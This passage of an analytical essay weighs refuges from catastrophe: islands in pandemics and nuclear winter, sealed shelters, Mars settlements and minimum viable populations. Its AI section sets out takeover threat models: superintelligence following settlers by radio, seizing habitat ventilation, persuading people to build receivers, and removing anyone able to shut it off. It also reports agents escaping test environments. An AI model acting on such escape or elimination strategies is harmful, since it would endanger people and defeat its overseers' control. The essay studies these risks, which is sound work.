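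Australia and New Zealand began mass vaccination against COVID-19 in February 2021 and had most of a year to carry it out before the virus spread widely. In 1918 there was no effective vaccine, so islands that delayed the virus's arrival could only hope it would grow milder. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the infection that arrived in August 1919 was milder than the mainland's, but McLeod and colleagues found no good data to confirm that the virus had weakened.

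In a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation, a vaccine might not be available. China and Taiwan developed their own during COVID-19, but a small island with no vaccine industry would depend on laboratories elsewhere, which might have stopped working. Its people would then have to wait for the pathogen to die out for lack of hosts. That is acceptable for a refuge meant to prevent extinction, since only some of its people need to survive. But the refuge would have to stay closed for longer than any country did during COVID-19, and with less trade.

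### Which islands, and by what measure

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, proposed choosing likely refuges in advance so that governments could prepare them. They compared 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border, in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. A later ranking by researchers in New Zealand used 14 factors, including education, military capability and health security. According to Newswise, the same three islands led, followed by Japan and Cuba.

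Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, at the top of these lists, all had very few deaths from COVID-19. Further down, the rankings were a poor guide to how an island would fare. Trinidad and Tobago was in the top ten, but estimates that Baum and Adams reproduce put its deaths at about 340 per 100,000 people by January 2022, more than in the United States. Tourism may partly explain this, since it spread the virus and made closing the border expensive.

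Boyd and Wilson noted that their first ranking left out how fast a government could shut its border after someone else detected the threat. It also left out whether part of a country, such as Tasmania, Hokkaido or New Zealand's South Island, might do better than the whole. Tasmania's record in 1919 and Western Australia's a century later suggest that it might.

### Nuclear winter reaches the islands too

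Burning cities can send smoke into the stratosphere, above the clouds, where no rain washes it out. The smoke stays up for years, spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. *Public health and nuclear winter* (2023) describes the most severe form of nuclear winter as winter temperatures in summer. Taken literally, the first premise fails here, because the smoke dims the sun over every refuge on the surface. The case for islands in the Southern Hemisphere rests on a weaker claim. Cooling would be milder there, because most of the likely targets are in the north and the ocean keeps nearby land from cooling as fast. Some of these islands also produce much more food than their people eat.

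Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, reduced existing estimates of each island's food production by the losses that climate and crop models predict. They then identified the islands that could still supply 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, five islands met this threshold: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. The same models predict that food production would fall by about 99 per cent in the United States and 97 per cent in China. The amount of soot a real war would produce is disputed. Boyd and Wilson cite one estimate of about 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia.

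They then compared the islands on 13 factors, including food, energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, political stability and defence spending. Australia again came first. It produces far more energy than it uses, and could feed tens of millions of extra people even in the worst case. But it is an American ally with intelligence stations on its soil, so it might be a target, and refugees could reach it through South East Asia.

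New Zealand would have enough to eat even if it lost 61 per cent of its crops, but Wilson warned of "a false security" in The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023). The country has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel, which powers farm machines, the lorries that carry almost all the food, and the ships that link the two main islands. Only 1.2 per cent of vehicles were electric when Boyd and Wilson wrote. Lubricants, tyres, fertiliser ingredients and electronic parts also come by sea, and foreign specialists often fly in to repair essential machinery. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade the country could decline towards an eighteenth-century farming economy as parts failed one after another. They reject Ord's view that New Zealand would probably keep most of its technology and institutions.

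They also accept that their earlier rankings of islands may have given trade too little weight. A refuge from nuclear winter needs as much contact with the outside world as it can get, unlike a pandemic refuge, which has to limit it. Whether New Zealand loses all trade or only trade with the north makes a large difference. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), which studies what the country could grow in a nuclear winter, assumes as its worst case that even trade with Australia stops. Shipping Australian fuel across the Tasman Sea might help New Zealand more than extra food would.

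*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey of the field, drew on 152 documents covering sunlight loss, infrastructure collapse and pandemics. It found no place resilient to everything. Australia did best but would still need continued trade and cooperation. Isolation and a large industrial base both help, but few places have both. Iceland does well on most lists but lies so far north that it would cool sharply if sunlight were lost. Agreement with the earlier rankings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey partly counted how often other works, including Boyd and Wilson's, named each country. Boyd is also one of the survey's authors.

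### Inside a sealed shelter

Islanders can protect themselves by controlling who lands, but they still breathe the same air as everyone else. A sealed shelter lets people control the air as well. In the simplest design, a fan draws air in through very fine filters, which catch the particles that carry germs or fallout. The fan also keeps the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through any cracks rather than in. People enter through an airlock, whose two doors are never open at once. The system needs constant electricity and spare filters, and it does not protect against an infected person who is already inside.

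Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, designed a shelter to address that last problem. Cold War bunkers stood empty until an alarm, so people seeking safety could bring in a microbe that had spread unnoticed. His shelter would always have a crew of about 150, a common estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. Most would be between 18 and 40. The government would pick them at random, as for a jury, and replace them about once a year. Each new group would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine before going in.

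The people in the shelter would have supplies for decades, and would grow some of their food in water without soil, next to tanks of fish. Growing food underground takes far more electricity than diesel generators could supply for that long, so Jebari proposes a small nuclear reactor that can run for 30 years without refuelling. The shelter should be roomy and have gardens, because people in small sealed communities tend to quarrel and become depressed. During the Biosphere 2 experiment, the crew split into factions while short of food and oxygen.

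Baum and colleagues also note that people, lamps and machines give off heat, so an underground refuge will slowly overheat unless it can pass the heat to the surface, to groundwater or the surrounding rock, or to a glacier. They also compare ways of getting food. Stored food takes up a great deal of room. Growing plants freshens the air but may require a connection to the surface. Making food chemically uses less energy than growing it, but people may not enjoy eating it. Some of the qualities they recommend conflict, such as secrecy, which protects a refuge from desperate outsiders, and accessibility, which lets people reach it in time.

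Someone also has to decide when to close the shelter and when to reopen it. Jebari suggests that it lock itself for a while after a signal that usually accompanies a global catastrophe, such as a worldwide stock market crash. Markets also crash for ordinary reasons, but a false alarm would cause only some discomfort. Missing a real disaster would be much worse, and that could happen because share prices would not react to an infection that nobody had noticed. For reopening, he considers a majority vote of the occupants, partly to restrain people desperate to find their families. The occupants would need good information to vote well, which is why Baum and colleagues want refuges to monitor the outside world. If the radio has gone silent, the occupants will know very little, and opening too early could undo the benefit of having sheltered.

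Jebari estimates the shelter's cost by comparing it with an Ohio-class submarine, which has a reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the shelter would cost about 3 per cent of the $700 billion he calculates for a Moon colony of 80 people, which excludes the colony's running costs. The comparison probably understates the shelter's cost, since a submarine carries supplies for months and the shelter would need them for decades. But the difference is so large that the shelter would still cost less than the colony even if the estimate were considerably too low.

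### Pathogens that are worse than COVID-19

Baum and Adams distinguish how easily a disease spreads from how much harm it does. A deadlier disease can make a refuge easier to maintain, because people have a stronger reason to obey the rules, but if it gets in it can also disable the staff who enforce them. A more infectious disease makes a refuge harder to maintain. In January 2022 they thought that a pathogen might have to be much more infectious than the COVID-19 virus before refuges stopped working. By April, with Omicron spreading in Shanghai, they suggested that even Omicron might be too infectious for any refuge that still had contact with the outside. A closed refuge might still work, but a large country could not close itself off without greatly damaging the world economy.

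In 1918 and 2020, the disease took weeks or months to reach the islands, and their governments used that time to act. Someone who wanted to kill everyone could instead release an engineered pathogen in several places at once, including the best-known refuges, and could use a published ranking of islands to choose targets. A shelter that is already occupied and whose location is secret has an advantage here, because it is harder to target and its occupants don't need a warning.

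If the pathogen spreads silently, it can enter a shelter when the crew changes. Suppose that it circulates for 12 weeks before anyone notices, that newcomers spend 4 weeks in quarantine, and that the crew changes once a year. A group that starts quarantine in the first 8 of those 12 weeks can carry the infection inside before the alarm. The chance of this timing is 8 in 52, or about 15 per cent. If a twelfth of the crew changed every month instead, at least one group would always start quarantine in that period. A 12-week quarantine would remove the risk in this example. Adding a second shelter that changed its crew six months after the first would keep at least one shelter uninfected, because both changes could not fall within the same 8 weeks.

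Islands have no such protection against a silent disease. Ordinary travellers would bring it in before anyone knew to close the border, as happened on a much smaller scale at Cape Nome. An island could prevent this only by quarantining every arrival all the time, even in years when nothing seemed wrong, and no country with an ordinary economy is likely to tolerate that.

Refuges can also fail because the danger may never pass. A pathogen that can live in soil, water or wild animals does not need human hosts, and wind or birds could carry it to an island that has closed its ports. During COVID-19, China was concerned enough about a milder form of this risk to test animals and destroy infected ones. Some biologists fear something much worse from mirror-image bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirrored molecules, and have called for nobody to make them. A sealed shelter would keep its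 occupants alive for as long as the filters and stores lasted. But unless they found a treatment or a way to clear land of the pathogen, they and their descendants would have to go on living behind filters.

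## Whether anyone could escape a hostile artificial intelligence

A filter keeps out a pathogen because the pathogen can't plan a way around it, but an AI trying to kill people could make such plans and might be able to travel. According to several published accounts, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised this problem with Elon Musk in 2012.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the leading AI companies, describes a lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work so long as superintelligent machines (those far more capable than people) didn't follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk had not thought of that danger and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to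 the technology.

The investor Peter Thiel told the story a little differently in a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. In Thiel's version, which UnHerd (2025) reports, Musk and Hassabis were discussing whether AI or interplanetary travel would matter more. Musk went quiet when Hassabis told him that "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars".

Both accounts are second-hand. Thiel was retelling a conversation between two other people, and the newspaper published its version eleven years after the lunch. Isaacson's *The Control Key*, a 2023 article for *Time*, quotes Hassabis himself about the visit. In that account, Musk wanted to go to Mars because of the risk of world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. But in Maureen Dowd's 2017 profile of Musk for *Vanity Fair*, Musk himself offered Mars as a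 refuge from AI. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017) picked out the phrase "bolt-hole" for this refuge. The accounts agree on Hassabis's objection but differ on whether Musk already saw Mars as an escape from AI when he heard it.

### Did Musk give up on Mars?

According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution*, Thiel also claimed that in 2024 Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project, though not as a technical one. Thiel had told Musk that he wanted to leave the United States if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk answered, "There's nowhere to go." Thiel later concluded that Musk had lost faith in Mars because he had come to think the "socialist" American government and "woke" AI would follow people there.

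The evidence for this change of heart is weak. In Thiel's account, Musk's remark answered a point about leaving the country, and Thiel drew the conclusion about Mars himself. UnHerd links the change to Hassabis's warning, but that came twelve years earlier. The fear is also political, and a Mars city that failed to free its people from a government on Earth could still keep them alive after a disaster there. Musk has continued to defend colonising Mars for that second reason. UnHerd notes that in May 2025 he told Fox News it was essential to civilisation's long-term survival in case something terrible happened to Earth.

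In the February 2026 interview *Elon Musk*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why AI would not follow him to Mars, since Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, would be on the ship. Musk replied, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He wanted consciousness and intelligence to last, and expected most future intelligence to be artificial and beyond human control. Patel asked whether this meant SpaceX's mission was for AI to carry on from Mars even if something happened to the humans. Musk agreed, but added that he was very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

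That same month he put the Moon ahead of Mars because his priority was "securing the future of civilization" and the Moon was faster, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he suggested humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, though he remained concerned about AI safety.

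Hassabis's objection does not apply if the aim is to spread intelligence of any kind, because taking AI to Mars is then part of the plan. But a settlement where only machines survived would not be a lifeboat for humanity in the ordinary sense. Greaves would accept successors capable of the same well-being, though nobody knows whether an AI system can have well-being.

### Why distance gives little protection

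Software can cross space as a radio or laser signal, which takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A one-terabyte AI system sent to Mars at 100 megabits per second would arrive in less than a day, and it could then run on any suitable computer that accepted it.

Machines also travel more easily than people, because they don't need air, food, water or a way home. According to Scientific American, Musk was aiming in 2025 to send five ships to Mars with robots and no crew, before sending people. Earth and Mars line up well for the trip about every two years, and a ship that leaves then takes roughly six months. A settlement might therefore get months of warning before an attack.

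An attacker that reached Mars might not need weapons. Settlers there would rely on computers to manage their air, water and power, and couldn't switch them off for long. An attacker that controlled a habitat's ventilation could kill everyone inside, because they couldn't open a window as people on Earth do when a building's ventilation fails.

The settlers might bring the dangerous system with them. In a filing with the American financial regulator, quoted in Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, SpaceX includes a "truth-seeking artificial intelligence" in the same plan as a Moon base and cities on other planets. If that AI turned against people everywhere, settlers on Mars would already have it with them.

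The Moon is worse than Mars in nearly all these respects, since ships reach it in days and signals in little more than a second. It may also be more exposed to lasers. In the comments on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, one reader cites an estimate that laser weapons don't work beyond about one light-second against targets that can react. The Moon is only just outside that range, while Mars is always far beyond it.

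### Settlements that cut themselves off

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall doubts Ord's view that an unaligned AI that reached one planet would almost certainly reach them all. A transmitted AI needs somebody to receive it, and Rendall expects that some settlements would refuse to listen, partly out of fear of AI. If there were ten settlements in the solar system, he thinks there is a reasonable chance that at least some would break off contact and find effective ways to enforce the ban.

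He admits that enforcement would be imperfect. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at persuading people to tune in. A settlement could use a very slow link. At 1,000 bits per second, which is plenty for written messages, the one-terabyte system would need about 250 years to arrive. But a much smaller program could get through, and so could a message that persuaded someone to build a faster receiver. Even one company can find isolation hard to maintain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of internal test environments and broke into outside systems, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk says he ‘hopes AI is nice to us’* (2026).

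Rendall suggests that a settlement might use a superintelligence of its own to keep others out. Its people would need to know how to build a safe one, and if they knew that before the disaster, Earth could probably have used the same knowledge. He also imagines settlements that give up modern technology, or lose it in some other catastrophe, and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions. This could not happen on Mars because, as another reader of the essay points out, people on other planets would probably need technology at least as advanced as today's just to stay alive.

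A reader who writes as titotal objected instead that an AI wouldn't need a receiver, because it could send an automated probe to kill the settlers, which is much easier than sending a colony. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to attack hermits on the far side of the solar system, and that a settlement able to see the probe coming would have the defender's advantage. Titotal answered that present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that settlements on barely habitable planets would be easier to destroy than Earth.

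Titotal has the stronger case about the AI's abilities. Defenders may well have the advantage against an opponent of similar strength, but this AI would have defeated eight billion people and might control whatever remained of Earth's industry, and the defenders might be a few thousand people under domes.

Titotal asked why an AI would bother to kill isolated islanders on Earth, and pointed out that many possible motives, such as a need to turn everything into computing power, would also apply to a colony on Pluto. A space lifeboat saves humanity only if everyone on Earth dies, including submarine crews and people in remote forests. An AI that had tracked all of them down would probably have a reason to continue to Mars. The main exception is an AI that killed everyone on Earth in a single act, such as poisoning the atmosphere, and had no interest in other planets.

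### What the AI would want

An AI that tried to acquire as many resources as possible would be among the hardest to escape. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks solar panels and data centres will likely cover the entire surface of the Earth, according to *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*. An AI that did this without regard for people would eventually need the ground under every island and shelter. A settlement on Mars might last longer, but the AI would grow stronger in the meantime. Delay helps only if things improve, as they did for islands that kept out COVID-19 until they had vaccines.

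Musk told Patel that such an AI would have little reason to eliminate humanity, because it would gain only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells and would lose the chance to see how humanity developed. He hopes to give Grok the goal of understanding the universe, so that it finds people more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that an AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than people. The small gain would protect humanity only if the AI valued people at least slightly. Otherwise, even a tiny gain would justify killing them if doing so took little effort. An AI that valued people this way could let them live on Earth, so they wouldn't need Mars.

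An AI might instead want to remove anyone who could switch it off or build a competitor. The scientists, factories and plans that would help a refuge rebuild civilisation would also make it a possible threat, so the AI would have a strategic reason to attack it, even on Mars. A refuge with its own superintelligence would be an obvious threat. People with no industry would be safer from this kind of AI, and the uncontacted peoples on Beckstead's list might outlast any Mars city. A secret shelter might also survive, but its builders would have to leave no trace in purchase records or satellite photographs.

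Refuges work best against an AI that is indifferent to remote people. Dowd (2025), in *We're all going to die soonish*, a column on the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, writes that AI will turn on people "inadvertently or nonchalantly". It might harm them through heat, pollution or the loss of farmland, without intending to kill anyone. A sealed shelter could withstand some of this, and people on Mars would escape all of it until the AI expanded there. If the AI kept Earth and most of the solar system, a few thousand people might live on permanently in whatever corner it left them. This would still be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could lose nearly everything they had hoped to preserve.

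The last possibility is that people misuse an AI that obeys them, for example to make a pathogen, start a nuclear war or set up a dictatorship. A refuge is then about as useful as it would be against the same disaster without AI, except that a dictator could use the AI to search for people who had left.

No one knows how Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI divides between these cases. If a self-sufficient Mars settlement would survive in a quarter of the cases behind that estimate, it would lower the total risk by up to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 in the earlier example of engineered disease. If it would survive in only one case in fifty, the reduction would be at most 0.2 points. A refuge that usually fails against AI could still be worth something because Ord puts the risk so high.

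### The developers' bunkers

Some people who build advanced AI have talked about their own shelters. Tad Friend's 2016 *New Yorker* profile, *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, quotes Altman, now the head of OpenAI, saying he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks, and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. The disasters he mentioned were an engineered virus, an attack by AI, and nuclear war over scarce resources. In a pandemic, his backup plan was to fly with Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

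These preparations make the most sense for the virus, and Altman seems to agree. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in 2023, he said that he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and that none of this would help if advanced AI went wrong.

The remark attributed to Sutskever comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). According to Hao's sources, he told OpenAI researchers in 2023 that the company would definitely build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence, and that going inside would be optional. In Hao's account, Sutskever expected governments around the world to want the technology and thought its leading scientists would need protection from them, though out of context the remark sounds like a plan to hide from the AI. A bunker might protect the scientists from governments for a while, but it would be a poor defence against a superintelligence,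 especially one that was inside with them.

### If AI is a one-time danger

Some supporters of space settlement accept that it would do little against a hostile superintelligence, but think humanity will face this danger only once. They expect somebody to eventually create an AI more capable than people. If that AI doesn't destroy humanity, any later hostile AI will have to compete with one that has a head start. Nuclear war and engineered disease, they argue, would remain dangerous for centuries, and space settlements would help protect against those.

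Without the 10 percentage points from AI, the one-planet risk in the earlier example falls from 16.7 to about 7.4 per cent per century. If all the remaining disasters were local to one planet, a second settlement as robust as Earth would cut it to about 0.5 per cent. In Thorstad's simple model, people who had survived the arrival of AI could then expect about 180 more centuries, compared with 8.5 if the danger from AI returned every century. But if half the risk from engineered pandemics, other human-made hazards and unforeseen ones came from disasters that struck both planets, the second settlement would lower the total risk only from 7.4 to about 4.4 per cent.

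This argument holds only if the first superintelligence protects people from later ones, which an AI that merely left humanity alone would not do. Several companies or governments might build similar systems at about the same time, and each much more capable generation could bring the danger back. An AI strong enough to suppress every future rival would also have enormous power over people, and the survivors might live under a permanent ruler.

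Even if the danger comes only once, it may come before there is a refuge to escape to. Musk told Patel in February 2026 that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years. Scientific American reported that he thought SpaceX could build a city on the Moon within a decade and would return to work on Mars in five to seven years. On these forecasts, humanity would have to survive the arrival of superintelligence without a self-sufficient Mars settlement. Such a settlement would mainly benefit people who had already survived that arrival, and who might by then have a friendly AI to help them build it.

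## Whether a refuge can live and recover on its own

A refuge that escapes a disaster still fails if its people cannot keep themselves alive once outside supplies stop. How hard this is depends mostly on how long they must go without those supplies.

Stored supplies are enough for a few years. A person eats about 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day, so 100 people need roughly 220 tonnes for ten years, which a warehouse can hold. Air and water are harder to stockpile, so a sealed refuge has to clean and reuse them in a closed life-support system. Even a nearly closed system loses some of its supplies over time. The International Space Station recovers about 98 per cent of its crew's water. If a refuge did equally well, and all its water passed through the people and machines every ten days, it would lose half its water in a little under a year.

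Settlers on Mars could dig up ice to replace it. But their digging machines would wear out, as would their pumps and the lamps over their crops. A refuge meant to last for generations therefore needs an industry that can make spare parts from local materials, along with the tools for making them. That would be hard for a small population, since even New Zealand's five million people rely on imported parts. A shelter on Earth can often manage without any industry because its occupants only have to last until they can go outside and farm, which settlers on Mars could never do.

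### Biosphere 2

The best-known trial of a closed system began in September 1991, when eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2 in Oracle, Arizona, for two years. Its greenhouses covered about three acres and included a farm and a small rainforest.

They ran short of food and lost a lot of weight in the first year. They grew about four-fifths of what they ate, and most of the rest came from crops raised in the building before the doors closed.

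The air was a more serious problem. As Nick D and Rob S recount, oxygen fell from 20.9 to 14.5 per cent over 16 months, and the crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing basic arithmetic. Staff outside then brought in liquid oxygen and pumped it into the building. At the same rate of decline, oxygen would have fallen to about 11 per cent by the end of the two years.

Oxygen fell because the soil contained too much peat and compost. Bacteria fed on this material, using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. The building's bare concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide, which plants could in principle have turned back into oxygen. This absorption also made the oxygen loss harder to explain. Without wind to strain them, the trees unexpectedly grew wood too weak to support their weight.

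A second attempt could use poorer soil and perhaps brace the trees. But the crew got through their mistake because people outside could supply oxygen. A settlement on Mars might wait more than two years for a delivery, so it would need enough spare oxygen to cover unpredicted faults. Biosphere 2 also drew its energy from outside. Its chief engineer, William Dempster, told Nick D and Rob S that a sealed habitat that had to provide its own energy and outside conditions would be "orders of magnitude more challenging". They conclude that anyone who wants a permanent town on Mars should first show that a reliable closed system works on Earth, where people can walk out if it fails.

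### How a small population could lose skills

The people in a refuge also have to pass on what they know, and a small group may be bad at this. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled this problem mathematically to explain the archaeology of Tasmania.

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea covered the land bridge and left them 200 kilometres from their nearest neighbours. When Europeans arrived, there were about 4,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians, whose toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and several kinds of net. The Tasmanians seem to have once had some of the tools they lacked. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool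 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappear. Fish bones disappear from the record at around the same time. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians probably lost warm sewn clothing too, since some of the bone tools were probably for making it.

In his model, every learner copies the most skilled person alive. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. How good the best learner is depends on how many people tried, because the best of a thousand will usually beat the best of ten. Let α be the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, β how widely the copies vary, and N the number of learners. Average skill then changes in each generation by

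−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The constant 0.577 comes from the statistical distribution Henrich assumes for the copies. Skill grows if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if N is below it.

Of the 4,000 Tasmanians, he estimates that perhaps 800 could have been learning any one skill, because men and women did different work and he leaves out children and the old. A hard skill, with α at 8 and β at 1, needs about 1,700 learners to avoid declining. With 4,000 learners it would improve by about 0.9 units per generation, but with 800 it would decline by about 0.7. An easier skill, with α at 5, would improve in both cases. In the model, this is why Tasmanian stone tools kept improving slightly while bone tools disappeared.

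If a refuge had 100 people, with 20 of them learning any given skill, then on this model it could keep only skills for which α/β is below about 3.6, compared with about 7.3 for Tasmania.

### Doubts about the Tasmanian case

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the archaeology does not fit the model. In their view, bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians demonstrably gave up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long afterwards the Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building seaworthy bark canoes and making shell necklaces, all of which are harder. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss of difficult skills, the Tasmanians should have stopped building canoes before they stopped making bone points.

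Whether the Tasmanians ever fished is also in doubt. Henrich reports a rival theory that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. He replies that seal bones still appear in the later layers but fish bones do not, and that his argument would hold without the evidence of fishing. According to Inside Story, later research has shown that the first Tasmanians traded extensively and had a complex religious life, which does not suggest a culture in general decline.

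Henrich argues that the Tasmanians could have used the tools they lacked. He compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who hunted much the same kinds of animals in a harsher climate. The Fuegians had bows, seal nets and sewn canoes, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps to make. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence against blaming the cold for the missing tools, but it does not explain why the Tasmanians kept their canoes.

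The statistical evidence that larger populations have more complex technology is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Of the other six, four found a link only with environmental risk. One of the two supporting studies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covered 40 small societies. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many tools they had and 39 per cent of the variation in how many parts the tools had. The other covered ten groups in Oceania. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes the evidence from both Oceania and Tasmania.

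Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, object that most of these studies counted only the people in each group, although a small group in constant contact with its neighbours also learns from them. The group's size is therefore a poor measure of how many people share its knowledge. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* raises the same objection to studies of continental peoples and finds simpler technology on islands with fewer people.

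Vaesen and colleagues also point out that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, who on average are no more skilled than other adults, so having more people around would not help. Henrich had already considered this. In his model, if people copy the best practitioner only some of the time, skills change more slowly, but the number of learners a skill requires stays the same. Vaesen had tested the model himself in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and concluded that it "largely withstands" more cautious assumptions.

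Laboratory results also conflict. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others, and the planes improved over successive generations of participants only when people saw one person's work. Those who saw more may not have been able to keep it all in mind.

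Tasmania is therefore poor evidence for the model. The mechanism remains plausible, but it works over thousands of years, and a refuge might lose a skill much faster. When an epidemic killed the Polar Inuit who knew how to make kayaks and bows, their community did without both until migrants from Baffin Island brought them back. A refuge could not count on such visitors. It would have books and recordings, which let a learner copy someone who has died, but skills such as surgery and welding cannot be learned by reading alone.

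A refuge can reduce the risk of losing skills by training several people in each trade. Suppose it depends on 500 trades and that, over ten years, each expert has a 10 per cent chance of dying before training a successor. With one expert in each trade, it will lose about 50 trades. With two it will lose about five, and with three it will probably lose none. Having three in each trade requires 1,500 experts, plus their children and everybody who does ordinary work.

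### How many people are enough

Published estimates of the smallest workable population range from about a hundred to tens of thousands, largely because they were made to answer different questions.

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) assumes that 100 people living close together could save the species. He bases this on genetic studies which suggest that groups of about 70 founded the populations of Polynesia and of the Americas. These people would live on Earth by hunting and gathering. If survivors were scattered and unable to reach each other, he thinks many thousands might be needed to save the species.

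In *Scientific Reports* in 2020, the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti reached almost the same number for Mars using a different method. He compared the hours of work needed for survival with the hours settlers would have. Running a water plant for fifty people takes little more effort than for ten, so the work per person falls as the settlement grows. He calculated that 110 people would have just enough time. The result depends heavily on how long each task takes, which nobody has measured on Mars.

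Genetic estimates of how many people a refuge needs vary widely. A population in which N people have children loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety in each generation. With 50 parents that is 1 per cent, or nearly a tenth after ten generations, which a healthy group could probably tolerate. Hanson suggests that a sperm bank, or some sturdier way of storing genes, could reduce the number much further, in principle to a single fertile woman. But he also mentions that the first humans numbered perhaps 10,000, which some people take to be the minimum for a species that reproduces sexually. The anthropologist Cameron Smith, writing in *Acta Astronautica* in 2014, recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for an interstellar voyage lasting about five generations. He wanted the travellers to arrive in good genetic health even if a disaster killed many on the way.

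| Estimate | Place | What the people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 | Polynesia and the Americas | Found a lasting population on fertile land |
| 100 (Hanson) | Earth | Live by hunting and gathering |
| 110 (Salotti) | Mars | Do all the work of staying alive |
| 14,000 to 44,000 (Smith) | A starship | Stay genetically healthy despite a disaster |
| 1 million (Musk) | Mars | Run a complete industrial city |

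Musk's figure of a million people is the only one in the table meant to cover a whole industrial economy, and it may still be too low. Hanson explains that the more people a society has, the more narrowly each can specialise, and that some products are possible only in a large society. New Zealand's population is five times Musk's figure, and it cannot make its own electronics. But it has never had to try, because importing them is cheaper, so its dependence on imports is weaker evidence than it seems.

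According to Nick D and Rob S, Musk has estimated that such a city would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion. They scale this down to 16,000 people and get $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. This assumes that 16,000 people would need the same equipment per person as a million, but a chip factory can't be scaled down in proportion to the number of people it serves. A town of 16,000 would either need far more equipment per person or have to keep importing goods.

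Robots might help with Salotti's problem, the shortage of working hours, because they could supply labour without needing food or air. But they would make the industrial problem worse until the settlement could build them itself, because each robot is another machine that needs motors and chips. Musk expects billions of robots to do most human work one day, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he predicted working humanoid robots by the end of the year. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, points out that Tesla's humanoid robot keeps falling behind schedule. Musk had said that same week that its production would at first be "agonizingly slow".

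### The Moon, Mars and children

At Davos Musk again argued that life and consciousness may exist only on Earth, so people must do everything possible to preserve them. The following month he gave a timetable that put the Moon first and resumed work on Mars between 2031 and 2033. A city that could survive without Earth would come later, and how much later depends mainly on transport. In his 2017 paper Musk envisaged ships carrying 100 people or more each, and estimated that a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars would take 40 to 100 years. Moving a million people at 100 to a ship would take 10,000 voyages. Spread over 40 to 100 years, that is about 200 to 550 ships each time the planets line up, not counting cargo.

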